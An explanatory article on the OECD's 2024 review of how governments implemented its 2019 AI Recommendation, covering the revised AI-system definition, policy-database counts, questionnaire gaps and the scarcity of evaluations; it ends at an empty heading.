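# The OECD's 2024 Report to Council on Implementing the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence

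## The 2019 Recommendation and the duty to review it

In the 2024 Report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries, reviews how governments have carried out its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The OECD's digital policy committee prepared the report, dated 24 April 2024 and numbered C/MIN(2024)17, for a meeting of ministers on 2 and 3 May. The OECD (2024) concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation, that the text was widely known, and that it remained "fit for purpose overall". The committee also proposed updates, many of them prompted by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and ministers adopted a revised text on 3 May.

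### A commitment without legal force

The OECD's governing body, the Council, can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A note at the end of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a Recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best to implement" the principles in it. An Adherent is a government that has formally accepted the text, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. Follow-up therefore consists mostly of reporting, in which governments describe what they have done and a committee gives the Council its assessment.

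Work on the text began in May 2018, when the committee agreed to form a group of experts to scope principles for trustworthy AI. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft and approved it in March, and the Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

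According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first signatories were the 36 OECD members of the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents, a net gain of four in four and a half years. They comprised the 38 OECD members, which by then included Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Because every OECD member had signed at the start, any growth had to come from outside the organisation.

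The core of the Recommendation is the ten provisions that the OECD calls its AI Principles. The headings below come from the 2019 text, which the committee was still using when it wrote the review.

| No. | Heading in 2019 | The request, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet |
| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
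| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let them understand and challenge its results |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe even under foreseeable misuse, keep records, manage risks |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of AI systems |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Fund research and open datasets |
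| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Widen access to infrastructure and to ways of sharing data |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Allow controlled testing and adapt existing rules |
| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach skills and support workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work together on technical standards and on measurement |

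Principles 2.1 to 2.5 are recommendations to governments, which can carry them out directly by passing a budget or amending a law. Principles 1.1 to 1.5 are harder to follow up because they concern the conduct of everyone involved with AI. Most of them refer to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people with an active part in building, deploying or operating a system. Adherents promise to "promote and implement" these five as well, but many AI actors are companies, and outside the public sector governments can act only indirectly, through laws, guidelines or funding. A review that collects government policies will therefore contain a lot about what states have asked of AI developers but little about how the developers have responded.

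### What the Council asked for

In the Recommendation's last clause, the Council instructed the committee to monitor implementation, in consultation with other committees, and to report "no later than five years following its adoption and regularly thereafter". The 2024 Report came four weeks before the resulting deadline of 22 May 2024.

The 2019 clause mentions only implementation, but the committee also examined dissemination and continued relevance. Ministers added those two subjects to the clause in May 2024. The OECD treats all three as part of the instruction in its background notes to the Recommendation.

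Implementation covers what Adherents have done to put the Principles into effect, including national strategies, statutes, ethical guidelines, research programmes and new government offices. The committee took the Principles one at a time, gave examples of national policies under each, and stated whether it saw progress. A law that obliges companies to disclose their use of AI counts as implementation of Principle 1.3, but readers cannot tell from a list of laws whether people affected by AI now understand it any better.

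Dissemination concerns whether the people who might use the Principles have heard of them. The Council had invited both the Adherents and the OECD's Secretary-General to spread the text, so the committee looked separately at what governments had done at home and what the OECD's staff had done to publicise the Principles and help countries apply them.

To assess continued relevance, the committee examined whether the wording of each Principle and definition still suited the technology and policy debates of 2024. This was the part of the review that could lead to amendments, since the Council has reason to rewrite a Principle that has gone out of date. If a government falls behind on implementation, the Council has reason to press that government rather than change the text.

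The Digital Policy Committee (DPC), made up of government delegates, was responsible for this work. Older documents call it the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP). The DPC worked through its Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which it created in 2022 because, according to the OECD, its work on AI had grown so much. This working party is a standing part of the committee structure, unlike the 2018 expert group also called AIGO, an informal, mixed body that drafted principles and then had no further role. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, runs the database of national policies and supports both the committee and the working party.

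The delegates who prepared and approved the review represented many of the governments whose record it describes. This is usual for intergovernmental reviews, and it helps that delegates know their own countries' policies and have some stake in acting on the conclusions. But they also have little reason to single out a government that has fallen behind.

### Monitoring from 2020 to 2023

By the time the five-year review fell due, the OECD had been collecting material for it for a little over four years. In February 2020 it opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website with data and analysis on AI policy, and set up an informal network of outside experts called ONE AI. The part of the Observatory most relevant to the review is its policy database, which the OECD built with the European Commission. According to an October 2021 leaflet (OECD, 2021), the database held more than 600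 policies from over 60 countries. The OECD now calls it a policy navigator and says it covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

Governments supply the entries through a structured survey. Twice a year, the OECD invites a national contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new national and regional developments. The contact point enters each policy as an "initiative", records the instruments it uses, and fills in fields such as its description, budget and target groups. Visitors to the site can sort the results by country, instrument type or target group.

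This design gives wide coverage at low cost and keeps the record reasonably current. But each initiative counts as one entry, whether it is a whole national strategy or a single training programme. Reporting is also by invitation, so a country's number of entries depends partly on how diligent its contact point is.

Before the 2024 Report, the committee approved two interim reports based largely on this database. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) covered only the five recommendations to governments. It drew on the database and on 24 case studies presented to a working group of ONE AI in 90-minute online meetings. Many of the case studies came from officials describing their own country's policy. Singapore, Germany, Korea, Chile, Egypt and the United States presented, as did a speaker from China's science ministry, although China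 is not an Adherent. The presentations were a good way to gather practical lessons but a weaker basis for judging how the average Adherent was doing, since countries with little to show seldom volunteer to present.

Galindo-Romero and colleagues found above all that countries were at very different stages. Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom had produced strategies with targets and budgets around 2017, a second wave followed in 2018 and 2019, and Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Turkey were still consulting or drafting in 2021. Most countries had issued guidelines for trustworthy AI that were largely in line with the OECD AI Principles. Evaluation was much rarer, and they could name only Canada, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission as examples of authorities that had begun to assess or report on the progress of their strategies. They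 also found that measures to address broader labour market changes, as opposed to training courses, were at a very early stage.

The second interim report, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, published in October 2023, gave policy examples for all ten Principles, including the five values-based ones that the 2021 report had left aside. It drew on initiatives that governments had reported by May 2023. It also compared how countries were trying to make AI trustworthy, from ethics frameworks to AI-specific legislation and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms can test a product under a regulator's supervision). ComplexDiscovery's summary, *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, highlights the growth in national strategies, from three in 2017 to more than 50, and the first moves from voluntary ethics frameworks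 towards binding rules. Canada and the European Union had proposed broad AI laws by then, while the United States and China leaned towards regulating sector by sector.

Together, the two reports gave the committee most of the information it needed on implementation. They contained much less on whether the Principles were well known or whether their wording was still adequate, so AIGO sent its delegates a questionnaire in December 2023 to collect some of the missing information.

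### The definition of an AI system, changed early

In 2019 the Council defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. While AIGO was preparing the review in 2023, delegates saw what the OECD calls a "window of opportunity" to update this definition separately, before the review was finished. The committee and AIGO approved a draft in a joint session on 16 October, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

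The opening words, "machine-based system", stayed. The OECD gave five aims for the rest, and each corresponds to a change in the wording:

| Wording of 2019 | Wording of November 2023 | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Clarify what a system's objectives may be |
| No mention of input in the definition | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Underscore the role of input, which may come from humans or machines |
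| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Gain clarity and match other international texts |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Reflect that some systems go on changing once in use |

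The addition of "content" is the easiest change to understand, because a chatbot that writes a poem is not obviously predicting, recommending or deciding anything, and few people drafting policy in 2019 had such systems in mind. The change to the objectives is probably more significant. A programmer gives a route planner an explicit objective, such as the shortest travel time, but a system trained on many examples may behave as though it has aims that no person ever stated. Under the old wording, somebody could have argued that the definition did not cover such a system. Replacing "real" with "physical" mostly tidies the wording, since a virtual environment is also real to the people using it.

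The definition is still broad. In its post announcing the new text, the OECD wrote that the definition typically covers techniques such as machine learning and older knowledge-based approaches, in which people write the rules. The DPC approved an explanatory memorandum on 15 December 2023, and the OECD (2024) published it in March 2024.

The OECD updated the definition only six months before the full review was due. The official explanation is that the definition had to remain technically accurate, including for generative AI, but that explains the change better than its timing. The likelier reason for the timing is that lawmakers elsewhere needed a definition to borrow. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*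 were among the notices reporting that the Act was expected to use the new wording. Looking back on 2023, the OECD wrote that AI legislation needs a definition as its foundation and to make rules compatible across jurisdictions, and it mentioned work in Brazil, the EU and the United States.

By April 2024, the AI Act was in the last stages of adoption and included the OECD's updated definition. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, had used the same definition in its convention on AI, whose text its negotiators finalised in mid-March. If the OECD had waited until the ministers met in May to change the definition, the change would have come too late for both texts.

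## What the report found about national AI policies

In January 2024 the OECD's policy database, which governments fill in themselves, held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of these, an average of about 18 each. The committee based its general finding that Adherents were carrying out the Recommendation largely on this database.

The OECD found that 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy covering the whole of government, and three more were preparing one. Most strategies had sections corresponding to all five recommendations to governments, with research and skills among the main priorities. Most also dealt with inclusive growth and human-centred values.

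### Counts by Principle

The OECD gave the number of initiatives for four of the ten Principles:

| Principle | Initiatives | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Over 300 | All jurisdictions in the database |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | About 290 | Adherents |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | 400 | Adherents |
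| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Over 200 | Adherents |

Some initiatives must count under more than one Principle, because these four figures add up to at least 1,190 and the whole database held only 1,020 initiatives. The last three alone add up to about 890, but the Adherents and the EU together had only 850 initiatives. The overlap is probably much larger than these sums suggest, because they leave out six Principles. For example, a national strategy with chapters on research, data and skills would appear in three rows of the table.

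Each figure is a count of the entries that touch on a subject, not a share of the total. The 400 entries under Principle 2.2 include general data strategies, technology roadmaps and AI measures that governments took during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the counts don't show that governments put twice as much effort into infrastructure as into skills.

### Who runs AI policy

Some Adherents to the Recommendation created a new office to run their AI policy. The United Kingdom set up an Office for AI inside its science and technology ministry, and the United States created a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office inside the White House. Others left the work with existing ministries and added a committee to oversee it, as Brazil did for its national strategy and Egypt with its National Council for AI. A new office gives AI policy its own staff, while a committee keeps decisions close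 to the ministries that already run schools, hospitals and transport. The OECD described both models but did not judge which worked better.

Many governments also sought outside advice. France has a national consultative committee on digital ethics and AI, and Canada has an Advisory Council on AI. In February 2022, Korea opened a forum where three expert committees, on ethics, technology and education, try to agree on how to build trust in AI. Canada also has an observatory that tracks the progress of its AI strategy, which is still rare.

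Spain and the Netherlands assigned public bodies to supervise AI. Spain announced a dedicated agency in December 2022, approved its statutes in August 2023 and appointed its governing body in December 2023. The Dutch government set up a unit within its existing data protection authority to supervise algorithms across all sectors.

### Guidance for most, rules mainly for the state

For the five values-based principles, most of what governments reported was guidance, funding or consultation. The OECD used the phrase "primarily non-binding" for the guidelines under Principle 1.2, and its examples for the other four look much the same. There were some binding rules as well:

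| Principle | Guidance, funding and consultation | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth | France helps small firms adopt AI; Germany funds environmental AI projects; Austria consulted over 160 experts and civil society organisations on its strategy | None among the examples |
| 1.2 Human-centred values | Korea's national ethics guidelines of 2020; Turkey's "trust stamp" for AI products | A rights assessment for algorithms that Dutch public authorities use |
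| 1.3 Transparency | A British standard for disclosing public-sector algorithms; public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam | A French law of 2016 on government algorithms; Spain's 2021 "Rider Law" on AI that affects working conditions |
| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Mexico's guide to analysing the impact of federal AI systems | Canada's directive on automated decisions; self-driving car laws in six countries |
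| 1.5 Accountability | Korea's self-assessment checklist; Singapore's AI Verify testing framework | Technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption |

Canada's directive requires federal institutions to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Officials therefore have to think about the consequences while they can still change the system, and outsiders can read their reasoning. The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment concentrates on human rights, and the OECD describes it as mandatory for public authorities.

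Both rules apply to the state's own use of AI, as do the French law and Norway's Public Administration Act, which requires public bodies to explain decisions about specific individuals. Such rules largely do not cover the companies that develop most AI systems.

The binding rules that did apply to companies usually covered one setting. France, Germany and Italy require employers to get worker representatives' agreement before monitoring staff with digital technologies, including AI. Japan imposes transparency duties on large digital platforms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is much broader, but it applies to AI only when a system processes personal data.

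The OECD also listed the transparency requirements of Canada's Consumer Privacy Protection Act among the binding measures, without mentioning that the Act was still part of a bill before Parliament, so its requirements were not yet binding.

### Research, infrastructure and skills

Governments reported more concrete results under Principles 2.1 to 2.5. In research, the main trend was the creation of national institutes and networks. Canada has three national AI institutes and Germany has six centres of excellence, and in 2022 Italy founded FAIR, a network that links universities, research institutions and companies. Brazil, Egypt and Peru, which are not OECD members, have also set up AI centres.

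Half of the Adherents, along with the EU, reported measures on computing and research infrastructure. Some support high-performance computing in general, while Canada, Israel and the United States are among those trying to improve access for researchers and start-ups. Korea and the United States also want to strengthen their domestic supply of AI chips.

Several governments funded language technology in their national languages. Examples include the Danish Gigaword Project, the Norwegian Language Bank, a ten-year Estonian programme and Israeli plans for datasets and models in Hebrew and Arabic. The OECD did not explain why, but there is a plausible case for public funding because smaller languages offer developers less training text and fewer customers.

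Skills programmes mostly served people who would build AI systems. Australia and Italy fund doctoral students, the United Kingdom offers master's courses for people without a technical background, and Singapore has a professional qualification for AI engineers. Ten Swedish universities jointly develop courses for people already in work. The OECD thought governments needed to do more for workers who will use AI without developing it, especially the low-skilled, because most existing training covered general digital skills.

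International co-operation also grew quickly. Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI, a research initiative launched in 2020. That same year, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement that covers AI. In December 2023, G7 leaders endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

### One law for AI, or rules for each sector

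Several governments set up controlled tests under Principle 2.3. Norway's data protection authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020, and Spain and the European Commission started one in 2022 to test the future AI Act on real applications. Governments disagreed more about what permanent rules should look like, and the OECD divided them into two groups.

Canada, Brazil, the EU and the Council of Europe each wanted one set of rules for AI in all sectors. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans systems with "unacceptable" risks and requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on the market. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was similar and concentrated on "high-impact" systems. Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 combined risk classes with a supervisory authority and rules on civil liability.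 The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that join it and leaves them to implement it domestically.

The United Kingdom, Israel and the United States preferred to rely on sector regulators and existing law. A 2023 British white paper set out non-binding principles and left each regulator to apply them in its own field, and an Israeli draft policy took a similar approach. In the United States, the White House published five non-binding principles in 2022 as a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that called for safety standards and placed requirements on AI developers and government bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks.

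"Sectoral" describes this second group only loosely. The British principles apply to every sector, and the American order covered subjects from privacy to workers' rights. The three countries were alike in not proposing a general AI statute.

Much of this has changed since April 2024. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Its duties start in stages. On 2 August 2026, enforcement began and further transparency rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with AI, which closely matches one of the requests in Principle 1.3.

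But the EU has postponed the most demanding part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

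Canada has in effect moved from the first group to the second by giving up its proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA was part of Bill C-27, along with the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world*. In June 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) tabled a new privacy bill, C-36, which would require organisations to be open about using automated systems for significant decisions about individuals. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Canada tables Bill C-36*, reads the country's new AI strategy as a sign that the government will deal with AI risks through targeted laws of this kind rather than a separate AI act.

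President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, calls it the first international treaty of its kind.

These later events weaken some of the evidence in the review. The OECD had cited AIDA as an example under four Principles (1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.3), and each lost that example when the bill failed. It had cited the American order under two, 2.3 and 2.4. The committee made clear that AIDA was only a proposal, and it could hardly have predicted what would happen to either measure. But a proposed bill or an executive order is a much less durable form of implementation than a statute, and a list of initiatives gives them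 all the same weight.

### How much of this came from the OECD

A government might fund AI research or publish ethics guidelines without ever looking at the Recommendation. The French law on government algorithms, for example, is three years older than the Recommendation. The review often presents three kinds of evidence together: copied text, citations and resemblance. Separating them helps show whether the OECD had any influence.

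The OECD's influence is easiest to trace in copied text. The EU and the Council of Europe both adopted its definition of an AI system, and the Council of Europe also used the simplified description of a system's life cycle that the OECD was then proposing. NIST's risk framework draws on a 2022 OECD method for classifying AI systems, which helps users judge risk in context (a translation tool raises different questions from a system for detecting diseases). There is little doubt about the OECD's influence in these cases, but a definition only settles which systems a law covers. Legislators could copy it word for word and still impose duties unrelated to the OECD AI Principles. According to the OECD, NIST's framework builds on the Principles as well as the classification method.

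Several countries drew on the OECD AI Principles in their own policies. The OECD wrote that Italy's strategy implements the Principles, that Korea and Turkey built them into theirs, and that Lithuania included some of them. Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico as a reference for advice on personal data. Canada's government said in a document accompanying its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) that the bill was aligned with the Principles, but it also named the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, so the OECD was one influence among several.

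Most of the evidence about the national strategies comes from the governments themselves, and it is hard to tell how much the Principles influenced the strategies. If an official added a reference to the OECD to a finished draft, that strategy would look the same in the review as one based on the Principles from the start. Lithuania's strategy is more informative than most because it includes only some of the Principles, which suggests that someone chose among them.

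Similarity between national policies and the Principles is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence that the Recommendation influenced governments. The committee found many common themes between national strategies and the Principles, and described most ethics guidelines as largely aligned with them. But the Principles are broad, and almost any government with an AI strategy will want research, skilled workers and fair treatment of its citizens. Some of the best-known strategies also date from around 2017, before the Recommendation existed.

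The OECD's descriptions of the British white paper show how easily these categories can be confused. In different parts of the review, the OECD wrote that the white paper's principles "reflect" its own, are "based on" them and align directly with them. Only "based on" clearly means that the British government used the OECD text. The wording is firmer for Israel's draft policy, which the OECD wrote draws on the Principles.

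The definition's influence is well established, and many officials probably used the Principles as a common reference. There is much less evidence that governments adopted particular policies because of the Principles.

### Gaps in national policy

The OECD reported progress on all ten Principles but said governments had done little in some areas. The most important of these was the effect of AI on work, which few governments were monitoring. The committee called for more attention to the number and quality of jobs and to who has access to them, and for more regulation of AI in the workplace.

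The OECD gives only three examples under this heading: an American advisory board on the skills gap, the 2023 executive order and a Singaporean guide to redesigning jobs. It does not describe any of them as collecting data on how AI affects employment. The lack of data matters because estimates of the possible effect are large and uncertain. The OECD cited 2023 research by A. Zarifhonarvar which found that generative AI could fully affect about 33% of the jobs in an international classification and partly affect another 37%, and added that firmer conclusions would need more peer-reviewed work.

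Half of the Adherents had policies to support computing capacity for AI, but few had surveyed what they already had and what they would need. The OECD named only a Canadian assessment from 2020 and a British review from 2023. Without such a survey, a government can't easily tell whether researchers lack machines or lack access to existing ones, problems which require different spending. The committee suggested that governments assess their needs first and then draw up national plans for AI computing.

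Public spending on AI research is also hard to compare, as the OECD acknowledged, and its own figures illustrate the problem:

| Government | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| France | EUR 445 million | Allocated to a national research programme for 2018 to 2022 |
| United States | USD 1.8 billion | Requested for non-defence AI research in 2023 |
| European Union | EUR 1 billion a year | Allocated to AI, including money from two broader funding programmes |

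The French figure covers several years of a single programme, the American figure is a request for one year, and the European figure covers AI more generally, so even ranking the three would be unreliable. Under Principle 2.5, governments should develop internationally comparable measures of AI research, but they did not yet have them for public funding, one of the more basic things to measure.

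## What governments told the OECD, and how strong the evidence is

In AIGO's December 2023 questionnaire, delegates answered questions about obstacles to implementation, the continued relevance of the Principles, and efforts to publicise them at home. The OECD also included questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI from a questionnaire it had used for the G7's work on generative AI.

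### Benefits and obstacles

According to the OECD, most Adherents reported positive outcomes from joining the Recommendation, and a few were neutral. They valued the Principles mainly as a common reference. Several said the Principles helped them align their policies with those of other countries, and several had used the Principles as a foundation for their national strategies. Adherents also said the Principles helped them allocate resources and encouraged them to involve universities, companies and civil society in policymaking.

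Governments had the most difficulty turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the principles are so general. For example, an official might have to write rules for buying diagnostic software for hospitals. Under Principle 1.2, the software should be fair, but the Principle doesn't specify which groups of patients to compare, which kinds of error to count or how large a difference between groups to accept. Some governments also lacked people who understood the technology, or money for policy work and investment.

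Respondents ranked productivity gains as the greatest opportunity from advanced AI, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. The risks they chose most often were cybersecurity threats and disinformation, and many also chose safety, as well as bias and discrimination. They widely named the governance of advanced systems as both the most important and the most urgent policy priority.

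Most governments thought the Recommendation could help them benefit from these systems, but they were more divided on whether it could deal with the risks. Several said that the Principles might not be enough without further measures such as regulation. One government wanted more work on whether the Principles were effective, particularly against risks from frontier systems (the most capable models at the time), and called for better ways of checking that developers follow them.

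### How many governments answered

The notes to the OECD's two charts of these answers give 17 respondents for the question on opportunities and seven for the question on risks, or 37% and 15% of the 46 Adherents. Yet the OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks. If only seven governments answered, "most" could mean four of the 46, and even all seven would be far short of a majority.

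The "seven" may be a slip for "seventeen". Both questions asked for five choices from a list, and it would be odd for ten governments to answer one and skip the other. The French version, the OECD's *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre de la Recommandation de l'OCDE* (2024), also has "dix-sept" and "sept", but its translators worked from the English text and would have carried over any mistake. Even seventeen is not most of the 46. The questions also asked for the view of "your country or region", so one respondent may have been the European Union, which is not among the 46.

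The two charts cover only part of the questionnaire, and the OECD did not publish an overall response rate, so readers cannot tell how many governments "most" and "several" refer to in the other answers. The governments that replied were probably more engaged than those that did not, which would make implementation look better than it was.

The answers about obstacles are less vulnerable to this problem. Governments had little reason to invent difficulties, and if the more engaged governments found the values-based principles hard to apply, the others probably did not find them easy.

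The evidence on dissemination is also thin. The OECD concluded that the Principles were "widely disseminated", but it described national examples from only nine Adherents. These were mostly strategies and guidelines that it also used as evidence of implementation. Some Adherents gave no examples, and the OECD commented that more efforts might be needed, but it left this caveat out of its conclusions.

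The OECD also reported that traffic to its OECD.AI website grew 350% in a year, to more than 50,000 monthly users in mid-2023. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the site carries AI news and data as well as the Principles, so much of the growth may reflect curiosity about AI in general.

### Checking the database

The OECD wrote that the large number of initiatives in the database demonstrated "Adherents' commitment and continuing efforts". The database is strong evidence of this only if its entries are accurate, and ideally someone would also have checked whether the policies worked.

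An outside researcher examined both points in August 2022, when the database held 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union. She and an assistant sorted the initiatives into types and compared the entries with information from the countries. She devised her own categories because the database did not define its types clearly and some initiatives fitted several.

Four entries were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments said that they had evaluated 48 of these, and she followed up every claim:

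| What she found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| A document without a stated method, which she counted as an evaluation in progress | 3 |
| No link to any evaluation | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

Four out of 814 is about 0.5%. Her standard was fairly strict. She counted a document only if it examined whether a programme had met its objectives and explained how it had done so. Germany's update on its AI strategy, for instance, summarised the measures taken since the launch, and she classed it as a report.

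Even the four successes provide little evidence about AI policy. One assessed Canada's national AI strategy, while the others dealt with Canadian funding for a genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority. She found all four useful and credible but none completely independent. CIFAR, the research institute that runs the Canadian AI strategy, had worked closely with the consultancy Accenture on the strategy's assessment.

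In response to a draft of the study, the OECD said that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. It also said that it encourages governments to evaluate their own programmes and to think in advance about the data they will need. The timing is a reasonable defence of a strategy launched in 2020, but the researcher pointed out that the database also included an Italian initiative from 1969 and a Belgian one from 1984.

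The defence also weakens with time. By April 2024 the programmes from 2019 and 2020 were four or five years old, and the OECD still described mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as rare. It expected these mechanisms to become more common as the strategies matured.

The 0.5% figure includes only evaluations that governments linked to, and there may be others that nobody entered. The study also covered countries outside the Recommendation, such as India, so the figure does not describe the Adherents alone.

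OECD staff said that contact points do not always have complete or current information from the many agencies that work on AI, and that some report everything while others report much less. This may explain some of the missing evaluations, but it is also a reason to trust the entries less. The researcher found some entries that were out of date or inaccurate, and she could find no other evidence of some reported actions, including public consultations.

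Growth in the database is hard to interpret. Between August 2022 and January 2024, the number of initiatives rose from 814 to 1,020, but the number of reporting jurisdictions also rose, from 62 to 70. Some of the increase must come from new contributors, and some may come from old programmes that officials had not previously entered.

### Ten Principles, one verdict

The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" by Adherents on each of the ten Principles. Only the conclusion on Principle 2.4, which covers skills and the labour market, included a reservation about implementation.

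The OECD set no baseline for 2019 and no target for 2024, and it gave no country a score, so it's not clear what would have led to a different verdict. The verdict could have been the same if only a handful of governments had been active rather than forty. Under Principle 1.4, for instance, the OECD listed self-driving car laws in six countries but didn't say how many Adherents had such laws in 2019, or how many still had none in 2024.

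A few figures in the review are better suited to measuring progress. Under Principle 2.2, the OECD cited its own Digital Government Index, according to which only 59% of OECD countries had a data strategy or similar instrument for the public sector in 2023. That figure is a share of a defined group of countries, and a later survey can measure it again. With one or two such figures for each Principle, the committee could have said where progress was fast and where it had stalled.

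The evidence shows that Adherents were active and that a number of them used the Principles as a reference. It can't establish that the Principles caused a particular policy, and it includes almost nothing on whether the policies worked. To learn whether Principle 1.3 on transparency was having any effect, for example, the OECD would need to know how often people received an explanation they could use after an algorithm refused them a benefit.

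The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor comes closer to measuring outcomes because it tracks harm from AI. It relies on media reports, since many incidents never become public in any other way. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, the number of incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. People used far more AI in 2025 than in 2022, and journalists wrote more about it, so the count could have risen even if every Adherent had fully implemented the Recommendation.

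### What governments asked for

Adherents used the questionnaire to request help, and most of the requests follow from the obstacles they had described. They wanted detailed guidelines, including some for sectors such as healthcare and finance, and several wanted the OECD to translate the Principles into technical standards and certification. Others asked for training and workshops for policymakers, or for expert advice on drafting and reviewing national policies. Some also recommended better monitoring of the Principles, with benchmarking between countries, which suggests that they, like the committee, lacked good comparative evidence.

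A shortage of material was probably not the main difficulty, because by April 2024 the OECD's online catalogue already listed more than 700 tools for trustworthy AI. Only 34 of them dealt specifically with generative AI, however. An official with little technical knowledge may find it hard to choose among 700 tools, and a longer list would not help much.

The OECD has since produced an AI Policy Toolkit, which seems to be aimed at this problem. In a June 2026 post listed under its *AI Risk & Accountability*, the OECD describes the Toolkit as a way for governments to turn principles into action, with practical guidance and policy examples. It says users can map their existing policies and identify priorities before they look at what other countries have done. This order makes sense for a government with few specialists. The examples will help more if they come with evidence of results, which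 governments rarely supplied to the policy database.

The OECD has issued Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI for companies, and Adherents had asked for this kind of guidance. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm connected with its own operations and its suppliers, acts on what it finds and reports on it. In a February 2026 post, Rashad Abelson and Barbara Bijelic of the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* series wrote that the guidance is meant to help businesses manage AI risks, meet global standards and build trustworthy value chains.

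With this guidance, a government that wants companies to follow the values-based principles can point them to a procedure instead of a general value. The OECD also runs a reporting framework, developed from the G7's work, through which organisations that develop advanced AI can report how they reduce risks. These reports give the OECD some information directly from developers, which the policy database could not provide, but this information is also self-reported.

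On technical help, the OECD was already preparing reviews of AI policy in Germany and Egypt when it finished the 2024 Report. A review of a single country can be much more detailed than a database entry. The researcher who checked the database also suggested that governments review each other's major AI programmes, as they already do at the OECD for development aid.

### The OECD.AI Index

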